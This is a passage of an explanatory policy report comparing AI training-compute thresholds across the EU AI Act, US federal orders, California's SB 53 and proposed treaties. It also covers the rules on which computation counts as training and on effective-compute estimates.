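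The EU's institutions agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, with a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. This covered the best models already on the market, since Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4, the leading model at the time. President Biden's executive order, signed about six weeks earlier, set a threshold about five times GPT-4's compute, which no known model had reached. The order's main purpose was to inform officials about the next generation of models, whereas the EU wanted to impose duties on the current one.

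The order had a second threshold of only 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, presumably because a fairly small specialised model might help someone design a pathogen.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the think tank CSIS, traces the high American thresholds to Biden's order. President Trump revoked that order before any of the three states adopted its figure of 10²⁶. The federal government had chosen the figure to anticipate future models, but by the time the states adopted it, the largest existing models had reached it. In October 2025, the month after California's governor signed SB 53, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that outside analysts put a few models above the threshold, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI, and expected other major companies to cross it soon.

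Regulators' capacity may also have influenced the choice of threshold, since a lower threshold means more reports to read. The EU set up an AI Office for this work. California's reports go to its Office of Emergency Services, which mainly prepares for earthquakes, fires and floods. A simpler reason for state legislators to choose 10²⁶ was that companies already knew the number.

The federal government no longer uses a compute threshold for frontier models. The Trump administration's June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary scheme and let the director of the National Security Agency decide how much training compute a covered model must have, according to Mondaq.

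### How many models exceed each threshold

The available counts come from outside analysts, who have to estimate the training compute of most commercial models. Epoch AI found 81 models above 10²³ FLOP by April 2024 and more than 30 above 10²⁵ by June 2025. Mondaq counted "a handful" above 10²⁶ in the second half of 2026 and cited projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

In 2025, Kumar and Manning separately forecast that there would be between 103 and 306 models above 10²⁵ and between 45 and 148 above 10²⁶ by the end of 2028. The projections in Mondaq are compatible with this. Growth from 30 models to 200 in three years is a factor of almost 1.9 a year, which gives about 56 models in 2028, near the low end of Kumar and Manning's range for 10²⁶.

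### Should the EU raise its threshold?

Erben and colleagues advise the EU to raise its systemic-risk threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶. More than 30 models had already passed 10²⁵ when their study appeared, and they want the threshold to catch 10 to 20. They do not tie the threshold to a fixed level of capability, because better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed to reach any given level.

The same fact supports a lower threshold if the purpose is to prevent a particular kind of harm. If algorithmic progress is equivalent to doubling compute every nine months, as the law-journal article estimates, a developer in December 2026 could match a 10²⁵ FLOP model from December 2023 with about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. If a model was dangerous enough to regulate in 2023, an equally capable one is still dangerous three years later, unless society has become better at defending itself. On this reasoning, the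 threshold should have fallen by a factor of 16 over those three years, whereas the proposal in the study would raise it by a factor of ten.

The Carnegie Endowment notes that DeepSeek's 2025 models fell below the American threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, although tests by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation indicated that they were far more vulnerable to hijacking and jailbreaking than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Hijacking means using hidden instructions to take control of an AI agent, and jailbreaking means persuading a model to ignore its safety rules. DeepSeek-V3's pre-training used an estimated 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so lowering the American threshold to the EU's present 10²⁵ would not have covered that model either.

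Raising the EU threshold makes sense if the AI Office can examine only a couple of dozen models properly, and the Act's definition of "high-impact capabilities" does refer to the most advanced models. The Commission could still designate a smaller model that worried it, but it would first have to notice the model, and a developer below the threshold would have no duty to notify anyone. As CSIS points out, the state laws include no similar power, so their choice of threshold matters more.

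### Anthropic's proposal for a federal threshold

In 2026 the AI company Anthropic proposed federal rules that use the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that the rules would cover developers that train models above that threshold and either earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. A supermarket chain with large sales but little AI revenue would therefore be exempt unless it spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research, and a laboratory that trained such a model and spent that much would be covered even if it had no sales.

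Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, renewed the call for legislation on 30 November. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek news report, lists mandatory tests by government agencies or licensed third parties among his proposals. Under the proposals, the government could also block a model's training or use if its capabilities passed certain limits and its safeguards had not improved to match. Being covered by such a law would therefore affect a company more than being covered by SB 53, which mainly requires companies to publish and report.

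David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected the same day. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he said that 10²⁵ FLOP was about a hundredth of the roughly 10²⁷ FLOP used to train leading models. He also said the rules could burden smaller developers, who would find the costs harder to absorb than richer rivals would.

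Sacks's objection would be much stronger against a bill that kept the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold but dropped the revenue and research tests in Anthropic's framework. A training run of that size costs about $7 million to $12 million by the estimates given earlier, and many start-ups can raise that much, but those tests would exclude nearly all of them.

The factor of 100 is also little evidence of whether models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP are safe. If algorithms improve at the rate above, a new model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP would perform about as well as one trained with 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP using 2023 methods, which is eight times GPT-4's compute. Such a model may be unimpressive by the standards of late 2026 but still able to help someone attack a computer network.

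### What Anthropic has said about its own models

During the same dispute, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish gave a very different impression of how much compute leading models use, saying that the company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. He did not give totals for any of them or explain what he had counted.

His statement and Sacks's figure can both be true. Sacks may have meant other companies' models, or only the largest ones. "Most" refers to the number of models, and a developer that sells several sizes of model can train most of them below 10²⁶ FLOP and its best one far above. The two men may also have counted compute differently. A model with 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP of pre-training and 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP of reinforcement learning exceeds 10²⁶ only if both are counted.

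If McCandlish used California's counting rule, most of the Claude models released in 2026 are not frontier models under state law. Anthropic could still be a large frontier developer, because one model above 10²⁶ is enough. It would then have to provide a safety framework and regular assessments of the risks from internal use. But SB 53 requires a transparency report only for frontier models, so Anthropic could release its smaller models without one. If none of its models exceeded 10²⁶, the law would not apply to Anthropic.

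Without knowing the counting method, nobody outside the company can tell which of these cases applies. It is also unclear how far below the threshold the models are. A model at 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP would probably have a successor above the threshold within months, while one at 2 × 10²⁵ would suggest that 10²⁶ is too high to cover a leading company's ordinary products. McCandlish's remark helps Anthropic's case for a lower threshold, which is some reason to treat the remark with caution, though a lower threshold would also bring more of Anthropic's own models under regulation.

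Anthropic's proposal would make these uncertainties less important because it combines a low compute threshold with a high financial one. The main models of the largest developers are probably well above 10²⁵ by any reasonable count, so a disagreement of a factor of two or three would rarely change who was covered. The revenue and research tests would mostly determine which developers were covered, and accountants know how to audit those. With a threshold of 10²⁶, many leading models may be within a factor of three of it, in which case their developers' duties depend on the counting rule.

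The effect of a federal threshold on the state laws would depend on whether Congress let those laws stand. InfoCom reports that Amodei wants federal law to set minimum requirements and let states adopt stricter ones. In that case, a large developer's model at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would fall under federal rules only, and one at 2 × 10²⁶ would fall under both federal and state rules. But a draft bill that Anthropic circulated to lawmakers would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. If Congress did that, the states' 10²⁶ thresholds would lose most of their effect.

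Congress had not passed such a law by early December. In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, Wiblin judged Congress very unlikely to override the states during the session then under way.

### A cap on computing for AI research

California may soon regulate a different quantity, the computing power a company devotes to having AI systems carry out AI research. On 18 November 2026 the state published recommendations that include a power to limit recursive self-improvement, which the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes as an AI model designing its own successor without human input. According to Wiblin, the state could do this by capping that computing power. Developers would also have to disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI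 kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

These are only recommendations, and legislators could not propose bills until 7 December. A cap of this kind could not use the same figure as SB 53, because much of the computing would come from running finished models to write code, plan experiments and read results, which a model's training total does not normally include. Regulators would also have to separate this work from customers' use of the same models on the same chips. The definition would need a minimum, since an engineer who asks a model to fix one line of training code is in some sense using AI for AI research.

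### Limits in proposals for international agreements

Some researchers want treaties that forbid large training runs. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals and found that four, all from 2025, gave numerical limits: *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* by Scher and colleagues, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre. The other four focus on how to verify an agreement, without giving numerical limits.

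| Proposal | Training prohibited above | Training licensed or monitored above | Hardware prohibited above | Hardware licensed or monitored above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | No figure | 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | No figure | No figure | No figure |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP/s | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s |

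The prohibitions set limits that differ by up to a factor of 1,000. The 10²⁷ FLOP limit is close to Sacks's figure for the leading models of 2026, so developers could keep training models of roughly the present size. Under a 10²⁵ limit, DeepSeek could train V3 again but Meta could not train Llama 3.1 405B again, and a 10²⁴ limit would rule out both.

Scher and colleagues would also prohibit more than 10²³ FLOP of training after pre-training. DeepSeek spent roughly 20% of R1's training compute on these later stages, or about 8 × 10²³ FLOP if pre-training took 3.3 × 10²⁴. R1 would therefore have exceeded this limit about eightfold, and would have been prohibited even if its base model had been legal.

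The proposed ban starts at a tenth of the compute at which the EU requires tests and incident reports because it aims to stop anyone from building superintelligence too early. A government with that aim would rather prohibit some harmless models than permit a dangerous one. Koopmanschap and Barten expect limits of this kind to fall over time as better algorithms reduce the compute needed for dangerous capabilities. The EU study instead recommends raising the threshold to keep the number of regulated models manageable.

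A hardware limit can be stricter than the training limit set alongside it. *A Narrow Path* limits clusters to 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, or about 10,000 H100s at their dense 16-bit speed. At 40% utilisation, such a cluster would take almost eight years to reach the proposal's training limit of 10²⁷ FLOP. It could perform only about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year, so in practice developers would stay far below the training limit unless they combined several clusters. Aguirre proposes the same training limit but allows hardware ten times faster, at 10²⁰ FLOP/s, which could reach the training limit in under ten months. Biden's order required only a report at that capacity.

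Scher and colleagues propose monitoring clusters starting at 16 H100s, which fill two ordinary servers. At 40% utilisation, these chips would take about 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP, where the proposal starts monitoring training, and about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, where it prohibits training. Such a low chip threshold would give inspectors plenty of warning about a single small cluster and make it harder for a developer to combine many of them for a prohibited run. It would also subject many universities and small companies to inspection.

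## Which computation counts as training?

A developer has to decide which computation to count before it can compare its model with any of these limits. Suppose it uses 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP to pre-train a language model and 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP for reinforcement learning. It also uses 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train a larger "teacher" model. Running the teacher to write private training text for the smaller model takes 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and failed experiments take another 10²⁵ FLOP.

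If everything counts, the total is 4.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Under the European Commission's guidelines it is 1.2 × 10²⁵, because they leave out the teacher's training and the failed experiments. Erben and colleagues, whose study the Commission's research centre published, would also leave out the compute used to generate text, reducing the total to 9 × 10²⁴. The model is therefore above the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ under the Commission's rule and below it under the study's. If every figure were ten times larger, the American threshold of 10²⁶ would fall between the Commission's total and the study's.

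### The rules side by side

The Commission starts from the broad principle that developers should count all computation that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. Erben and colleagues use a narrower test, which counts computation if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state.

The Frontier Model Forum's brief has only a few rules on which computation to include, and California's SB 53 has a single sentence. According to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), SB 53's count covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning "or other material modifications".

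| Does it count? | European Commission, for the 10²⁵ threshold | Erben and colleagues | Frontier Model Forum | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tuning by the developer | Yes | Yes | Silent | Yes |
| Answers the model writes during reinforcement learning | Yes, under the general principle | Yes | Silent | Probably, as part of reinforcement learning |
| Private synthetic data | Yes | No, though the study notes that recital 111 lists it | Silent | Silent |
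| Public synthetic data | No | No | Silent | Silent |
| Discarded samples of private synthetic data | Yes | No | Silent | Silent |
| Training a teacher model | No | No, unless teacher and student train each other | Silent | Silent |
| Training a reward model | No | No, with the same exception | Silent | Silent |
| Models merged into one | Yes, all of them | Depends on the method | Yes, if the developer then trains them together | Silent |
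| Failed experiments | No | No | No | Silent |
| Evaluations | No | No | Silent | Silent |

SB 53 lists computation that must be counted but does not exclude anything else. A Californian developer could therefore leave out the compute used to generate synthetic data because the law does not mention it, while the state could argue that generating the data was part of the original training run. The version of New York's RAISE Act that passed in June 2025 did not list which activities count, but it had a special rule for models trained by knowledge distillation.

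The Commission's column applies only to the systemic-risk threshold. For other general-purpose models, the Commission counts only computation "directly contributing to parameter updates", which excludes generating synthetic data. A model with 9 × 10²² FLOP of training and 3 × 10²² of private synthetic data is therefore below the 10²³ threshold, but a model with a hundred times as much of each is above the systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵, where the synthetic data counts. Model H's total is also uncertain under the narrower definition, because the teachers' outputs may have shaped many of its parameter updates, but a developer could argue that running a teacher only prepares the data.

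Erben and colleagues would also let developers skip detailed tracking of activities that together use less than 20% of the total. They argue that estimates are uncertain by about that much and that thresholds are set a factor of ten apart. Reinforcement learning in the invented model takes 22% of the 9 × 10²⁴, so it would narrowly miss this exemption. A model with 8.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP of pre-training and 2 × 10²⁴ of reinforcement learning would have a total above 10²⁵, with reinforcement learning making up 19% of it. If the developer could leave that share out of its total, which the study seems to allow unless the regulator asks for it, the total would fall to 8.3 × 10²⁴, below the threshold.

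### The dispute over synthetic data

The text of the law supports the Commission's position, since recital 111 names synthetic data generation. Under the Commission's guidelines, discarded samples also count. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it counts the computation for all 100, because it needed them all to find the ten.

There is also a practical reason to count computation spent on better data. It can replace computation spent on training, so a rule that ignored it would reward developers for moving work from training to data. Epoch AI estimates that generating synthetic data for phi-4, a small Microsoft model, took about 25% as much computation as its pre-training, though Epoch calls phi-4 a relatively extreme case.

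Erben and colleagues reply that generated text is much like any other dataset. A developer can store it, sell it or train a different model on it. Text written by people requires no FLOP, so two developers with equally good data would report different totals if one hired writers and the other used a model. An auditor who looks at a dataset often can't tell which parts a model wrote, or which model. The compute needed for each sample also depends on how strict the developer's filter was, so the same paragraph might have taken ten attempts or a hundred. UltraFeedback, a public dataset of rated answers, contains output from 17 models, and the companies behind many of them have not disclosed how much computation they use.

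The argument from reuse seems weak, because a developer can also reuse a pre-trained base model, and nobody suggests leaving out pre-training for that reason. Varying filters are also only a small obstacle when the developer generated the text itself, because it has records of how many samples it made.

Bought data is hard to count because the buyer may know only its price. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* suggests estimating the computation from its market cost. At Heim and Koessler's price of about $7 million for 10²⁵ FLOP, $700,000 worth of generated text would represent 10²⁴ FLOP. That estimate would probably be too high, because the price includes the seller's profit and chips usually achieve lower utilisation when they generate text. A rough figure still seems better than the zero that the study's rule would give.

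The study accepts that recital 111 has to "temper" its recommendation, but its annex recommends leaving the generation of reusable synthetic data out of the count. A developer that followed the annex could conclude that it had nothing to notify when the Commission thought it did. The European Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) says the guidelines are not legally binding but will guide enforcement, so a developer would be wise to follow them over the study.

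The Commission's rule does not require developers to count the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, because such data may be impossible to distinguish from other public data. This exemption covers even data that the developer generated and published itself, so the developer of the invented model could put its generated text on a website and reduce its total from 1.2 × 10²⁵ to 9 × 10²⁴. Having to share the data with competitors may deter the developer, but data made to fix one model's weaknesses might be of little use to them. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* proposes generally exempting free, open resources, but letting regulators close a similar loophole by making developers count anything they had released themselves in, for example, the six months before development began.

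Another gap arises because the Commission exempts failed experiments in synthetic data generation whose results the developer discards. The developer in the example would count all 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP if it kept 1% of the samples, but none if it rejected the whole dataset.

The guidelines also do not explain what to do when one dataset trains several models. If five models each include the full 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the dataset, their declared totals together include 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for computation that was done only once. This causes no problem when a regulator compares each model with a threshold, but it would mislead anyone who added up the totals to estimate how much computing a company had done.

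Outside estimates mostly follow the narrower rule. Epoch AI counts compute used for pre-training and post-training but not for synthetic data generation. Its count of more than 30 models above 10²⁵ FLOP may therefore be lower than the Commission's would be for the same set of models.

### Reinforcement learning

The answers a model generates during reinforcement learning are usually called rollouts. Generating a rollout takes a third as much computation as training on it, so if the developer trains on every rollout, generation accounts for a quarter of the total. If the developer trains on one in ten, generation accounts for 77%. In the invented model, that would be about 1.5 × 10²⁴ of the 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

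Erben and colleagues count the compute used to generate the answers, and they explain why using AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself. It used about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP to search for each move and 10¹¹ FLOP to train on it, so counting only the training step would leave out more than 99% of the compute. The search counts under their test because the program's current skill determined which positions came up, and those positions would have been much less useful for training another program.

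This makes some synthetic data hard to classify. Suppose a model writes solutions to mathematics problems, a program selects the correct ones, and the developer immediately trains the model on them. The study would count the computation used to generate the solutions, because they depend on the model's current state. If the developer also saves the solutions and uses them for its next model, they look like a reusable dataset, which the study would leave out. The Commission's rule counts this computation in both cases, as long as the data stays private. This is a considerable advantage, because developers move freely between the two methods.

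The boundary matters more as reinforcement learning grows. In 2025 Epoch AI reported that the computation used for reasoning training, which teaches models to work through problems step by step and relies heavily on reinforcement learning, had been growing about tenfold every three to five months. Pre-training computation was growing four- to fivefold a year. At those rates, if reasoning training used a tenth as much computation as pre-training, it would overtake it in about five months. Developers would run out of chips if this growth continued, but it could easily have made reinforcement learning a large part of the total already.

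Everyone who mentions reinforcement learning counts it as training, so its growth matters mainly because the limits of the work are unclear. Developers also use models to invent the problems, build the simulated software in which the model practises, and write the scoring criteria. Epoch AI says that the developers of Kimi K2, a Chinese language model, had models generate whole environments of this kind. The Commission's general principle probably covers this work, but the study's test probably excludes it because the environments are reusable. If a developer spent 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP on pre-training, 4.5 × 10²⁴ on reinforcement learning and 10²⁴ on building environments, the model's training compute would be 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP without the environments and 1.05 × 10²⁵ with them.

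Even if everyone agreed on a model's total training compute, that total would be a weaker guide to the model's abilities than it used to be. According to Epoch AI, reinforcement learning raised the score of DeepSeek's R1-Zero on a difficult mathematics competition from 10% to 71%, using about a fifth as much computation as pre-training its base model. Using the same computation for more pre-training would almost certainly have raised the score much less. Two models trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP each can therefore have very different abilities if one used 2 × 10²⁴ of that for reinforcement learning and the other used almost none.

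### Teachers and reward models

Epoch AI gives DistilBERT as an early example of distillation. This small "student" model kept 97% of its teacher's performance and took only 3% as much computation to train. A threshold that counts only the student's training misses most of the computation behind such a model.

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* argues for counting the teacher model's training, because developers could otherwise move most of a project's computation into activities that don't count. It gives the example of DeepSeek-V3, whose reported direct development cost of under $6 million excluded the cost of R1, the model from which V3 had learned some of its reasoning.

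The example also shows why it is hard to count a teacher model's computation. DeepSeek built the published R1 on V3's base model, and V3 learned from an earlier model in the R1 series. If each model's total had to include the other's computation, the same pre-training would appear twice in both totals. A company that distils five products from one teacher would declare the teacher's computation five times.

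The Commission leaves out the teacher's training but seems to include running the teacher, at least when it generates private data. The teacher in the invented model might still be regulated separately. At 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, it is above the systemic-risk threshold, and the Commission treats a model as placed on the market if a company uses it internally for processes "essential for providing a product or service to third parties". The teacher arguably fits that description if the company could not have made its commercial model without it. If so, the company would have to notify the Commission about the teacher even if it never released it.

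Erben and colleagues count a teacher's computation as part of the student's training if the teacher supplies "soft labels", meaning the probability it gives to each possible next token, but not if it writes text. If the teacher in the example supplied soft labels instead of text, its 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP would count and the study's total would rise to 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the same as the Commission's. The distinction is hard to defend on the study's own terms, because a fixed teacher's soft labels for a fixed text do not depend on the student, and the developer could save them to train another student.

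Under the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025, a model distilled from a frontier model was itself a frontier model if the computing for it cost more than $5 million, which buys roughly 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP at Heim and Koessler's price. This made it unnecessary to decide how much of the original model's computation to count towards the distilled model. A small company that distilled a rival's model on a budget of $4 million would have been exempt.

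Both the Commission and the study leave out the compute used to train a reward model, which scores answers during reinforcement learning. But Erben and colleagues would count the training of both models when two models improve each other in the same process, as in generative adversarial networks, where one model makes images and another learns to tell them from real ones.

### Merged models

Developers sometimes build one model out of several. Suppose a company trains ten models on different subjects, using 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP for each, and combines them as the experts in a single mixture-of-experts model. The Commission adds up the compute used to train all of the combined model's parameters, which gives 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The Frontier Model Forum gets the same result if the company then trains the combined model further. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest of the ten training runs,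 or 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would put the model below the EU threshold.

Their reason is that combining models adds much less capability than the total computation suggests. They admit that a developer could hide computation by joining many models of similar size, but had seen no evidence that anyone did. For models whose parameters the developer averages, they instead recommend counting a shared base model once and adding the separate training of each version. Ten versions of a 7 × 10²⁴ base model with 5 × 10²³ of extra training each would come to 1.2 × 10²⁵. It is not obvious why the training computation should be added up for averaged models but not for expert models.

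The Forum's rules count models separately if they work side by side but the developer never trained them together. A chatbot and a safety filter used in this way would each have their own training-compute total.

### Experiments, evaluations and safety training

The Frontier Model Forum excludes discarded versions of a model because information from them does not explicitly enter the final one. Erben and colleagues compare such experiments to earlier research by other people, which nobody counts even though it also helps a developer. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* disagrees with the exclusion, partly because developers may train several models and keep the best. A developer that trained five versions at 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP each would have used 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in total, and may well have a better model than a rival that trained only one.

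Counting everything would also be unfair, because a laboratory that made many mistakes would have a higher total than one that got the same model right first time, although the two models would be equally dangerous. Excluding failed experiments therefore seems right for a measure of capability. Excluding full-size candidates for the final model is harder to justify, because choosing the best one directly improves the result.

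The Commission exempts computation that improves the model "only through lessons learnt by humans". Read literally, this exemption would not cover experiments that AI agents design, interpret and use to change the training program themselves, because no human need learn anything from them. A developer that automated its research would then have to count work that competitors with human researchers could leave out. The Commission may not have intended this, but there is an argument for it, since automated research can turn computation into better models without waiting for people.

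Evaluations are less controversial. The Commission exempts them, along with red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Counting them would give developers close to a threshold a reason to test less.

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* would extend this reasoning to training that serves only to reduce risks to society, such as teaching a model to refuse criminal requests, provided the developer justifies the exemption in a report that others can audit. Erben and colleagues advise against this exemption because training meant to make a model safer often also makes it more capable. The Commission counts all computation that directly contributes to parameter updates, so it includes refusal training.

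For now, safety training probably uses too little computation to affect whether developers skip it. The study's example is one stage in the training of Tülu 3 405B, an open model based on Llama 3.1 405B, in which the model learned to prefer highly rated answers. That stage took about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or roughly 1/80,000 of the computation already used to train the model.

### When does a modified model become a new one?

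The European Commission considers a model's life to begin with its large pre-training run, and everything the original developer does to it afterwards belongs to the same model, even after release. Developers below the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP therefore have to keep monitoring the total. A model released at 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP that receives another 4 × 10²³ of reinforcement learning every month would pass it in the third month, and its developer would have to notify the Commission. Counting compute used after release goes further than recital 111, which refers to activities "prior to deployment".

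The rule gives an odd result when a developer makes several products from one base model. Suppose it pre-trains a model with 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, then uses another 10²⁴ FLOP to create each of ten specialised versions. Each version has had 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training. If all ten count as the same model, as a literal reading of the guidelines suggests, the total is 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The Frontier Model Forum treats variants separately. When several exceed a threshold, it would have the developer report only the best one in each six-month period.

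California leaves more to the developer. SB 53 requires a transparency report for a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The National Law Review notes that a large developer must explain in its safety framework how it decides whether a change is substantial enough to require a report. Two companies could therefore reach different conclusions about the same update.

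The EU has a separate rule for changes made by another company, which becomes responsible for the modified model if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. Suppose a company takes a model trained with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and adds 2.5 × 10²⁴. Total training compute is then 1.05 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but the company takes on no duties because it added less than a third. The original developer did not make the change and may not know about it. If the company had added 3 × 10²⁴, it would have become the provider of a model at 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and would have had to notify the Commission.

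It can also be unclear who made a modification, because many companies fine-tune a model through the developer's online service and never receive the parameters. The Commission would decide these cases individually and suggests looking at who controls the parameters.

Under SB 53, a company is a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, more than 10²⁶ operations. The law therefore does not cover a company that uses 10²⁵ FLOP to modify someone else's frontier model. Under California's earlier bill, SB 1047, fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations would have created a new covered model, according to a California State Assembly analysis. For an original model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, that is a tenth of the training compute, whereas the EU's limit would be a third, or 10²⁶. The Commission prefers a limit relative to the original model's compute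 because training on the same amount of new data takes more computation for a larger model.

### Computation after release

Further training after release can count, but ordinary use of the model does not. Recital 111 covers computation only up to deployment, the Erben study treats use by customers as outside the purpose of a threshold for developers, and neither SB 53 nor the Forum's brief mentions ordinary use.

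A model with 100 billion active parameters takes about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP to produce a token, so a short answer of 500 tokens takes about 10¹⁴ FLOP. If the model first reasons for 50,000 tokens, the answer takes about 10¹⁶ FLOP. A billion such answers take about 10²⁵ FLOP, which equals the EU's threshold for training.

There are good reasons not to count the computation used to answer users' requests as training. The total mostly reflects how popular a model is, and greater use does not make a model more capable. The computation behind a single answer is more relevant, since a model that reasons for longer can often solve harder problems. According to Epoch AI, tools such as web search or a programming environment can also greatly improve a model's results without further training. However training computation is counted, a model below every threshold might therefore perform as well as one above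 them if its user pays for enough computation.

If a developer trains its next model on the current model's answers to customers, those answers are private synthetic data. Taken literally, the Commission's rule would include the computation that produced them, and a billion long answers would reach the 10²⁵ threshold before pre-training began. The developer would presumably object that it did the computation to serve customers and would have done it anyway. The guidelines do not settle the point, although their count of private synthetic data includes even the samples developers discard.

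## What do AI companies mean by effective compute and by the size of a training run?

Even if every developer used the same counting rule, a model trained in 2026 would usually be much better than one trained with the same compute in 2023, because developers have found better model designs, training methods and data. AI companies and researchers allow for this with a measure called effective compute. The formula is

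E = G × C

where C is the training compute in FLOP and G is the efficiency gain, the factor by which better methods reduce the compute needed for a given level of performance. Suppose a developer's 2023 method needed 10²⁴ FLOP to reach a certain level and its 2026 method needs 10²³. G is then 10, and a model trained with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the newer method has an effective compute of 5 × 10²⁵. The developer would have needed roughly that much to get an equally good model in 2023.

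A model's effective compute depends on which older method and which measure of performance the developer chooses for the comparison. Heim and Koessler give the example of a model with four times GPT-4's effective compute by test loss, which is the model's error on text kept out of its training. If a developer doesn't say what it compared the model with, an effective compute of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP looks just like ordinary training compute. A company that says its new model used "ten times the compute" of the last one could mean either quantity. If its methods had become three times as efficient since then, ten times the effective compute would take only about 3.3 times as many operations.

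Researchers first measured these gains in image recognition. Hernandez and Brown found in 2020 that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012, had fallen by a factor of 44 in seven years. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) estimated that better algorithms doubled effective compute about every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval from under four months to over two years.

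### Estimates from prediction errors

The best-known estimate for language models comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and compared how well the models predicted standard samples of text. Their starting point was a scaling law:

L = L₀ + A/Pᵃ + B/Dᵇ

L is the loss, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. L₀ is the loss that would remain however large the model and dataset became, and the other letters are constants that the researchers estimated from the data. They assumed that better methods have the same effect as multiplying P and D by a fixed factor each year. Since training compute is about 6 × P × D, the two growth rates add. If effective parameters and effective data each doubled every 16 months, effective compute would double every eight months.

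They found a doubling time of 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is a gain of about 2.7 times a year, which people usually round to three, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3. A later calculation with updated data widened the range to between 1.5 and 64, according to *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an Epoch AI newsletter article by one of the study's authors.

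Extrapolated from 2014 to 2023, the estimate implies a total gain of about 22,000-fold. Training compute grew about a millionfold over the same period, so effective compute would have grown about 22-billion-fold. But the researchers did not directly observe even a 10,000-fold gain in their data. Developers adopted better methods and bought more chips in the same years, so the two effects are hard to separate. The calculation also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill, another researcher, has argued that this assumption could make the estimate far too high or too low, and that the true growth rate might be as little as a ninth of the published one.

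### Estimates from benchmark scores

Loss is a poor guide to whether a model can write software or solve a chemistry problem. Benchmarks, which are standard tests of such abilities, are more informative, but most become too easy within a few years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) therefore combines 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one scale, which gives each model a capability score and each benchmark a difficulty score. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should get about 50% on it, and the expected result rises with capability along an S-shaped curve.

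They then related capability to training compute:

S = k × ln(C) + b

S is the capability score, k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the methods. Estimating k required models of different sizes that a developer had trained in the same way. Only three families had enough data. All three were versions of Meta's Llama with four models each, and their average k was 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

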